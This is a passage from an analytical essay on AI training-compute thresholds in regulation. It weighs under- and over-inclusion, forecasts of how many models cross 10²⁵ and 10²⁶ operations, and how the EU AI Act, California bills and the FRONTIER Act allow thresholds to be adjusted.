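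Switching also complicates the evidence from a 2026 price cut. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened when two new OpenAI models were discounted from 27 July to 14 August.

| Model | Discount for most of the period | Tokens per day | Implied spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times as many | 2.2 times | 1.9 |

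The last two columns, which follow from the first two, are less clear evidence of a Jevons effect than they appear. About three quarters of the market share these models gained came from other companies' models, and most of the rest from OpenAI's own. Both models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. After OpenRouter's half-price offer ended on 14 August, the price of both models doubled, yet daily use over the next six days averaged 38 per cent more than during the offer, which suggests that factors other than price were increasing use.

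Some evidence suggests that cheap models create new demand. Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI that one popular app offered free, won a large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week of its release. Use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new model enlarged the market. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same platform, finds Jevons-like growth for some very cheap models but describes demand overall as inelastic. It compares models that differ in quality as well as price, so it can't isolate the effect of price.

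*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports another figure, 1.42, and claims to validate the paradox empirically. But the figure comes from a simulation in which the price suddenly halves, so it describes how simulated customers behave and adds no evidence about real ones.

These estimates concern how customers buy answers, not how developers change their training runs when training gets cheaper. A fall in the price of answers affects training only indirectly, for example by increasing the revenue available for the next model.

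### Bigger budgets and a smaller run

OpenAI's recent models are the clearest evidence that total computing can grow while the largest training run shrinks. The company had used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations in pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

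The reason was that new methods of reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Before then, they had typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of further training would achieve the same performance, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. These figures are illustrative, and Epoch AI suggests in the same article that GPT-4.5 may have cost closer to $500 million.

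On a simple reading of Amodei's argument, OpenAI should have put the saving into a bigger run. Epoch AI thinks it couldn't do so quickly, because reasoning training needs many experiments and carefully made practice tasks, and both take longer with a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic's coding models, so it trained a smaller model as far as it could and released that.

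OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. At the rental price used earlier, $9 billion would pay for about 65 training runs of 10²⁶ operations, so the size of GPT-5 doesn't suggest that OpenAI was short of money for computing. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. Neither those experiments nor customers' use of a finished model counts towards a model's total under the thresholds. When OpenAI cut its prices in July 2026, it said that meeting demand would take both more compute and more productive compute.

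GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The American threshold is about five times GPT-4's compute, so most of those models were below it. The fivefold yearly growth comes from the models with the most training compute, which weren't always the most capable. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, was very large but didn't clearly beat its competitors' best models.

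Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training would soon use a large part of all training compute, and further growth would require larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said that shortages of good data or practice tasks might prevent this.

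### The strongest models and a given capability

If developers do return to larger runs, the Jevons effect can help keep the strongest models above a fixed threshold, but it doesn't keep a given capability there. Suppose the largest training run in some year takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations and produces the first model with a dangerous capability. If the largest run then grows fivefold a year, it takes 5 × 10²⁷ operations two years later, 50 times the American threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, reproducing the original capability by then takes only 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. This second figure doesn't depend on how much the largest run grows, because C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ has no term for total spending.

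More spending may even bring the compute needed to train the capability below the threshold sooner, because part of the money pays for experiments, and some of these lead to methods that raise g. Strong demand for chips could raise rents and make the capability more expensive to train, but training would still take the same number of operations.

Amodei's argument has the same limit. If developers with more chips keep using better methods to build better models, export controls can still affect which country leads. For the same reason, a compute threshold can still identify the leading developers, as long as they train their best models with large runs. But Amodei starts from the same premise as the critics, that each level of capability gets cheaper to reach.

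## Will a fixed threshold capture too many models?

If the largest training runs keep growing, the leading developers will stay above a fixed threshold, but more and more other developers will cross it too. Ordinary companies will be able to afford training runs that once needed an exceptional budget, and their models will then come under rules that legislators wrote for a few very large companies.

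This over-inclusion has different causes from under-inclusion. Dangerous models drop below a threshold because algorithms improve. Ordinary models rise above it because budgets grow and each dollar buys more operations, which would happen even if nobody ever improved an algorithm again:

training compute = budget × operations per dollar

The largest training run grows fivefold a year, so a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a fifth the size of the largest run next year and less than a hundredth the size of the largest in three years. A run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs only about $14 million at the rental price used earlier. Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold includes one from the Saudi oil company Aramco.

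The European threshold already fails in both directions: it covers GPT-4, from March 2023, but not DeepSeek-V3, which is newer and apparently stronger.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They began with the total compute used for AI, including both training and running models. Epoch AI's database of notable models implied growth of 6.3 times a year, while a more detailed outside forecast gave 3.4. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first:

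(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

They then assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, serving customers and other uses.

The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which most of it went to the biggest models. In 2023 the largest run was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and models within a factor of ten of it took 90 per cent of the year's training compute. Kumar and Manning assumed that the largest run would take between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's total, which leaves room for at most 20 runs of that size at 5 per cent and two at 50 per cent. Their program drew models at random in each size range until the compute for that range ran out, and repeated the whole forecast 1,000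 times.

When the paper was written, about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ operations and two exceeded 10²⁶. The table gives the paper's median forecasts of the cumulative totals, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
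| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

A fixed threshold captures more new models each year than the year before. If the threshold were instead set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, the median would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year.

Raising the threshold tenfold would delay the problem by only about two years. The median forecasts for a 10²⁶ threshold are 47 models at the end of 2027 and 81 at the end of 2028, almost the same as those for 10²⁵ two years earlier.

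Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and all the true counts fell within their 90 per cent intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data from the same years and some intervals were very wide. For models above 10²³ operations in 2023, for example, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the true count was 54.

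The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Several of its assumptions are based on only about six yearly data points, and the weights in the growth calculation are subjective. Epoch AI's database also includes only models that are notable in some way, such as having a million monthly users or costing over $1 million to train. It therefore misses many smaller models, which biases the medians downwards. This bias is probably worst for the 10²⁵ figure in 2028, when the largest training runs may use a thousand times that much compute.

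A count of models also differs from a count of models with legal duties. Some of these models are available only in China, and the AI Act may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. But the forecast leaves out companies that substantially modify someone else's model, and they may acquire duties of their own.

### Newer counts

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations, and another 22 that it thinks are below that level but can't rule out. The list stops at releases from mid-2025, so today's total is at least that high. Only two estimates exceed 10²⁶: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Claude Opus 4 came out after Kumar and Manning wrote, so Epoch AI has apparently lowered or dropped its estimate for one of the two models above 10²⁶ in their baseline.

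Such revisions are likely because most developers don't publish the figures. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and eight of the models have no numerical estimate. For some of the others, it worked backwards from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Given these uncertainties, the list is consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2025 but is a weak test of it.

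A second forecast gives similar numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from a projection that the largest training run will grow by a factor of 4.6 each year, then estimates how many models will cluster below it. Its median forecast is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and 235 by 2030. In a pessimistic scenario, where companies finish the data centres they are already building and then stop increasing their investment, the total reaches 61 by 2030. Both forecasts use the same database, so they aren't independent.

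More recent hardware data suggest that Kumar and Manning's growth rate may be too high. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The outside forecast that Kumar and Manning used assumed similar growth, 2.25-fold a year, in the stock of suitable chips. But it also assumed that the share of this stock used for AI would grow by half each year, which can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100 per cent. If AI compute grew only 2.5-fold a year from 2024, the total in 2028 would be about a seventh of the total implied by 4.1-fold growth. The number of models above the thresholds would still rise, but more slowly.

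### More capable models at the same compute

A fixed threshold captures too many models only if some of them don't pose the risk it is meant to address. A long list of covered models doesn't show this, and better algorithms make it harder to judge. At the working range of 3 to 10 times a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency, a training run of 10²⁵ operations in late 2026 achieves what would have taken between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ operations three years earlier. The new model is ordinary compared with the best models of its day, but it may be far more capable than the models legislators were worried about.

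Whether a fixed threshold captures too many models depends on what the law is meant to catch. The AI Act's definition concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model that has fallen well behind is outside the Act's purpose, even if it is better than GPT-4 was. Rank matters less for a law meant to prevent catastrophic harm, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous if 80 others can do the same.

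Over-inclusion is also a smaller problem under the American state laws, because their threshold is ten times higher and their duties are lighter.

### The cost test in SB 1047

California's vetoed bill would have partly guarded against over-inclusion because, as computing got cheaper, some models that met its compute test would have fallen below its $100 million cost threshold.

A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million on the hypothetical chips from the first section, at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour. Suppose the number of operations a dollar buys grows by 37 per cent a year, between the hardware rates of 30 and 43 per cent from the earlier sections.

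| Years later | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations $100 million buys | Coverage begins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | $101 million | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 2 | $74 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | $54 million | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

For about a year the cost test changes nothing, because every run above 10²⁶ operations also costs more than $100 million. Once a dollar buys more than 10¹⁸ useful operations, the cost test exempts a growing range of runs that the compute test alone would cover. That point comes after 15 months if operations per dollar grow by 30 per cent a year instead of 37, and after 28 months if growth stays at 37 per cent but the starting rent is $3 an hour.

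If $2 an hour was the right price when Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and prices follow the trend, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost between $70 million and $78 million by December 2026, and the cost test would already exempt some models. But strong demand for chips can keep rents above the trend. The hourly price is also misleading when chips get faster. A chip two and a half times as fast as the one in the example would reach the changeover at $3.60 an hour, not $1.44.

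Utilisation matters just as much. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. At $2 an hour, the same run would cost $278 million at 20 per cent utilisation and $93 million at 60 per cent. A highly efficient developer could therefore have been exempt from the start, while a less efficient competitor training an identical model was covered.

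The cost test would have corrected only for cheaper operations, so growing budgets would still have brought in more models. If the largest training run uses five times as many operations each year, and a dollar buys 1.37 times as many, a fixed operations threshold falls behind by a factor of 5 a year and a fixed dollar threshold by 5 / 1.37, or about 3.6. The test would also have made under-inclusion worse by exempting dangerous models that were cheap to train, even if they used more than 10²⁶ operations.

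### Pressure to raise the European threshold

The EU's AI Act, already in force, places duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or otherwise narrow the rules.

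The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, some of which may not sell in Europe. So by mid-2025 the number of providers was still within the range the drafters had planned for, though the number of models had grown well beyond the handful in 2023.

France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, well known for his warnings about AI risk, supported a revision too.

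In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) released six studies by outside experts, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Writing for themselves and not for the Commission, they recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations because the current one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

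Their own forecast only weakly supports any particular number. For dates between August 2025 and August 2026, it ranges from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI's list had already passed 25. Kumar and Manning's medians are more useful. They imply about 17 new models above 10²⁶ in 2026 and 23 in 2027, so the proposed threshold would meet the target of 10 to 20 for only about a year.

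The Commission has been slow to act. In November 2025 the technology lobby group CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that a package of changes to the AI Act had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold". LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still had not committed to a change and that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. The package of changes became law in July. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed many of the AI Act's other duties but left those for systemic-risk models on their original timetable.

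### What the extra models cost

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. If it follows the code of practice, it also writes a safety framework that sets out levels of risk, which of them are acceptable, and when it expects its future models to reach higher ones. Before release it must identify and analyse each systemic risk, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. Lighter tests and monitoring continue for as long as the model is in use.

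For a company that spends billions on AI, this is a minor expense. For one that spent $14 million on a training run, it could add a lot to the budget, and Erben and colleagues worry that a low threshold could keep smaller developers out of the market. The code reduces the burden somewhat. Under it, the effort should be proportionate to the risk, providers need not repeat assessments that are still valid, and small and medium-sized companies should have simpler ways to comply.

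The regulator can't reduce its own work so easily. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to expand its safety unit to 100 people. That would be almost seven people per model if the unit oversaw 15 models. It would be 1.3 with Kumar and Manning's median of 77 models at the end of 2026, and only 0.6 with 165 models two years later. These ratios are too low, because the totals include models that developers have withdrawn or never sold in Europe. But the July amendment also gave the AI Office more work by making it the only supervisor of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. If its experts have to divide their time among many harmless models, they are more likely to miss something in a dangerous one.

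### Contesting the presumption

Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets a provider contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. In principle, this corrects over-inclusion case by case.

Timing makes the presumption hard to contest. Erben and colleagues think a provider can normally tell shortly before the main training run, once it has committed the chips, that a model will exceed the threshold. There is no model to test yet, so the provider can only compare its design with existing models. If it waits for test results, it may have to comply in the meantime. The code gives signatories four weeks after notification to confirm their safety framework, whereas a large training run usually takes two to six months. The drafters of the safety chapter asked for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption, and Bengio and other experts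 supported a similar mechanism.

Even with a quick procedure, the regulator would have to examine a case for every model whose provider objects. How hard those cases are depends on what the provider has to show. Under the Act's relative definition, it should often be enough to show that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. Ordinary benchmarks can show this, so it is much easier than proving that a model has no dangerous abilities, which is close to impossible.

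## Can thresholds be adjusted, and in which direction?

Contesting the presumption corrects a threshold for only one model at a time. A regulator could instead change the threshold for all models. This is a common reply to the charge that thresholds become obsolete, but it is incomplete unless the people making it also say whether the threshold should go up or down.

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) favour compute thresholds as a first filter but give reasons to move them in either direction. They note that better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same compute, so the threshold has to fall to keep covering the same capability. But they also argue that efficiency gains bring more start-ups and academics above the threshold, which burdens them and the regulator, so it may have to rise.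 They call this a possible regulatory dilemma.

More developers cross a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Better algorithms add to the burden on developers only if the regulator lowers the threshold in response. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing doesn't change what a given number of operations can achieve. A regulator who raises the threshold just to spare developers is therefore accepting more risk.

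### Constant capability and constant rank

One way to adjust a threshold is to keep it at the same level of capability:

T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ

T₀ is today's threshold and g is the yearly factor by which algorithmic efficiency rises. The other way is to keep it at the same distance from the leading developers:

T(t) = k × M(t)

A frontier-connected threshold is kM(t), where M(t) is the compute used in the largest training run so far and k is a fixed fraction, such as a tenth. If the largest run grows by a factor r each year, the threshold does too.

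Both rules in the table start at 10²⁶ operations. The table uses the working range of 3 to 10 for g and the historical fivefold growth for r.

| Rule | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Constant capability, g = 3 | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Constant capability, g = 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
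| Constant rank, r = 5 | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |

After three years, the thresholds under the two rules differ by a factor of about 3,400 at g = 3 and 125,000 at g = 10. At the rental price used earlier, and with chips getting 1.3 times cheaper a year, a run at the constant-capability threshold would cost about $2.3 million at g = 3, while a run at the constant-rank threshold would cost $7.9 billion. If the largest run grew only 2.5-fold a year, the thresholds would still differ by a factor of about 420 at g = 3.

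Heim and Koessler think the threshold may not have to fall as fast as efficiency rises, because a given capability can become less dangerous as society adapts to it. Their point fits into the first formula as an extra factor:

T(t) = T₀ × (a / g)ᵗ

Here a is the yearly growth in the capability that society can safely absorb, measured in the compute needed to reach it with today's methods. If g is 3 and a is 2, the threshold falls only to 3 × 10²⁵ in three years. If a equals g, the threshold should stay fixed, and if a is larger than g, it should rise.

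Nobody has measured a. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as the upper limit on how fast the threshold may have to fall, which assumes that a is at least 1. But they say malicious actors could become more numerous or more willing to use AI. a could then be below 1, and the threshold would have to fall faster than efficiency rises.

They expect thresholds to rise mainly because regulators began with so little knowledge. A precautionary threshold covers models that might be dangerous, and once tests show that some of them are not, the regulator can raise it. This works only if the tests are reassuring, and the sudden improvement in cyber skills that AISI found in April 2026 was instead a reason for more caution.

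### Who can change the number

The American and European measures give the power to adjust the threshold to different bodies, on different schedules.

| Measure | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | Either | "On a regular basis" |
| SB 1047 | A California agency | Either | By January 2027, then yearly |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Bureau of Industry and Security | Either | By amending its own rule |
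| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either | When necessary |
| SB 53 | California legislature, with official advice | Either | Advice yearly from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years |

The executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Heim and Koessler wanted the Secretary to check the threshold at least every couple of months. In two months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1.2 at g = 3 and 1.5 at g = 10, so such frequent checks would catch the drift while it was still small.

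SB 1047, the best-known bill with a fixed compute threshold, would have kept its number, 10²⁶, for only about two years, until the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the threshold by regulation, while the $100 million cost test would have stayed in the statute.

Under SB 53, which California enacted, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them.

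In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that placed controls on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kumar and Manning point out that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, could have moved that threshold in either direction. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework. It had already revoked Biden's executive order, 15 months after he signed it. An administration that can easily update a rule can often easily remove it too. Neither measure lasted long enough to show whether officials would have kept its threshold current.

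### The European number

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when technological developments make this necessary. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under powers given to it by the EU's legislature, so the amendment doesn't require a new law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

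Amendments under Article 51(3) are meant to make the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". Heim and Koessler connect this with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. They conclude that the provision arguably refers to a moving group of models at or above the frontier, so the threshold has to move with them, as under the constant-rank rule.

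Applying the rule to the European threshold supports raising it to about 10²⁶ operations, the figure outside experts recommended to the Commission in 2025. The 10²⁵ threshold was a fifth of the compute used for Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, and a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is 9.2 × 10²⁵. A constant-capability rule would instead lower the threshold to between 10²² and 3.7 × 10²³ operations by the end of 2026.

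The article gives algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as examples of relevant developments. Heim and Koessler suspect that the second example reflects a misunderstanding, since better hardware doesn't make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations more capable. They also criticise the article for leaving out improved knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

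The Commission appears not to have changed its threshold by early December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. It had made no commitment by April, when Bertuzzi described the threshold as an early test of how the EU would keep its rules both adaptable and legally predictable. The July amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

The Commission has reportedly faced pressure to raise the threshold. That would reduce the over-inclusion described in the previous section but make under-inclusion worse. Raising a threshold tenfold exempts as many capable models as 2.1 years of algorithmic progress would at g = 3, or one year at g = 10. The Commission's power to designate smaller models individually would only partly make up for this.

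### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

Under section 3(f) of the federal bill, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold, as well as the revenue and spending thresholds for larger developers. The section does not allow the official to lower any of them, which would require another Act of Congress.

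The standard in the same section could easily require a lower threshold. Each threshold must be set at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't. The official must take into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of developing models, inflation and the effect on regulated companies.

The bill defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, regardless of how a model ranks against others. The definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If developers found a way to build a model that poses this risk with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would have to be below 5 × 10²⁵ to meet the standard, but the official could only leave it at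 10²⁶ and publish the reasons for not raising it.

The definition leaves some room for an argument based on rank. For weapons, it covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". An official might reason that once anyone can download a model offering the same help, a new model with that ability adds no catastrophic risk, which would support a higher threshold. But another clause weakens this reading, because it excludes the risk from a model's information only if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model.

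The bill's wording also fits a case for raising the threshold. If several years of tests show that models just above 10²⁶ operations are harmless, then under the standard the law should exclude them. The bill allows for this possibility but not for the discovery of a dangerous model just below the threshold.

Under the bill's definitions, its obligations depend on compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes them as depending on what a system can do. Section 3(f) is therefore the only part of the bill that would let an official change the compute threshold in response to new evidence about what a given amount of compute can do.

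The official must review the thresholds at least once every two years, and an increase can take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule. If the official first reviews them two years after enactment and publishes a final rule the same day, the first increase takes effect two and a half years after enactment. The table shows what happens in that time to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations when the bill becomes law. The last column assumes that the official then raises the threshold to 10²⁷.

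| Yearly efficiency factor | Fall in compute needed | Operations needed after 2.5 years | Gap below a 10²⁷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16-fold | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 160-fold |
| 6 | 88-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 880-fold |
| 10 | 316-fold | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3,200-fold |

Without the increase, these gaps would be ten times smaller, but they would keep growing after the review. The official could raise the threshold sooner than the table shows, without waiting for a review, but would still have to go through the ordinary federal rule-making process, which usually includes a public comment period. Meanwhile, if the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would be 56 times larger in two and a half years, so even a tenfold increase would leave the threshold far below it.

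The 180-day notice requirement is odd because the official can only raise the threshold. Notice normally gives companies time to prepare for new duties, but raising a threshold creates none, so the delay only keeps developers under their old duties for another six months. The delay would make sense if the official could also lower the threshold.

The bill's sponsors want to keep it narrow. Obernolte said it concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said it focuses on only a handful of companies. Letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it serves that aim. A start-up planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations can then be sure that no official will later bring its model under the law, because only elected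 legislators could expand the law's reach.

Critics who worry about dangerous small models have the stronger argument by the bill's own standard. Barnett, writing about an international limit on training rather than this bill, argues that governments must lower a compute threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Congress could act quickly after a clear warning, but it has not yet passed even the first version of the law.

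If the federal threshold became too high, states might set lower ones, provided federal law let them. The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. If that ban covers lower thresholds, California could not adopt one. Trahan's November revision would let more protective state laws stand, so California could lower its own threshold.

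None of the reported changes in Trahan's revision concerns the updating power. But Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a policy news service, thinks Democrats may push for stronger safeguards in the new Congress. A small change to the bill's wording would be enough to let the official lower the compute threshold as well.

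A legislature that doesn't trust officials to lower a threshold could set a lower one from the beginning. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements after pre-training, but algorithmic progress in general would use up that buffer in one to two years. A lower threshold would also cover more harmless models as soon as the law took effect.

### Following the largest run

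A frontier-connected threshold could move without waiting for a legislature or an official. Kumar and Manning describe a version that a regulator would reset every three months. The regulator would identify the largest model so far, and any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of its compute would have extra reporting duties. Developers would know the threshold in advance, at least for those three months.

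Their median forecast for this threshold is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with 90 per cent intervals that start at 6 or 7 models and end between 25 and 35. A threshold at about a third of the largest run lowers the median to 6 to 8 models, and one at about a thirtieth raises it to 20 to 24. A regulator could plan its staffing around these numbers much more easily than around the rising totals for a fixed threshold.

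The steady median comes largely from the way they built the forecast. They assume that about 90 per cent of each year's training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the sizes of these models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average size is about 0.39 times the largest. With s as the largest run's share of all training compute,

number of models ≈ 0.9 / (0.39 × s)

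With s at its middle value of about 16 per cent, the formula gives 14 models. It doesn't include the total amount of compute, so growth in the industry alone can't raise the number, but a change in s can. If the largest run took 5 per cent of the total, there would be about 46 covered models, and if it took half, fewer than five. The actual numbers from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, which are uneven but don't show the steady rise that a fixed threshold produces.

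Setting the threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run. Developers rarely publish this, and any error in an outside estimate of M(t) produces the same error in the threshold. Regulators could require confidential reports from developers, but the largest run might take place in a country that shares no information. A company could then gain or lose duties because of a competitor's model it knew nothing about.

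One very large training run could also exempt all other models. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. If a company trains a mediocre model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and a better model that took 4 × 10²⁶ is no longer covered. Llama 4 Behemoth shows that this is possible, since it was very large but not clearly better than its competitors. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to be able to correct even a threshold that moves automatically.

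A more basic objection is that the rule releases old dangers. Suppose the largest run so far produces the first model with a dangerous capability, and the threshold is a tenth of that run. The compute needed for the capability then falls by a factor of g each year while the threshold rises by a factor of r. They meet after

t = ln 10 / ln(g × r)

years. With r = 5, this is about 10 months at g = 3 and 7 months at g = 10. A fixed threshold at the same starting level would last 25 months and 12 months. The original model itself would fall below the threshold after about 17 months, although it would be as dangerous as before. A law could keep the duties in place for models it had already covered, but not for new models with the same ability.

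The rule would do little about the open-weight models discussed earlier. Even if Grok 3, from early 2025, were still the largest training run, the threshold would be a tenth of its compute, or 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations. V4-Pro's pre-training took less than a quarter of that. Kumar and Manning accept that the merits of a frontier-connected threshold depend partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute amount of compute or its position relative to the frontier.

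### Hanson's case against holding capability constant

If absolute capability matters, the threshold has to keep falling, and the law will cover more and more developers. The economist Robin Hanson treats this as a reason to doubt strong regulation of AI. In a September 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of 3-fold to 30-fold. More countries, firms and other organisations can therefore make, buy or rent powerful AI. He concludes that a regime keeping the same controls on the same level of AI would have to expand quickly and "without obvious limit".

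Hanson expects regulators to start with specialised chips and data centres and then move on to other hardware. He sees no clear boundary between AI and other software, since developers might build powerful systems with quite different designs. He thinks an AI agency could end up supervising most computing, because regulatory agencies often widen their scope.

Hanson's figure is for the cost of getting answers from a model, not the cost of training one. But the cost of training a model to a given capability probably falls by a factor of 4 to 13 a year, once cheaper chips are included. That is within his range, so his premise still holds for training.

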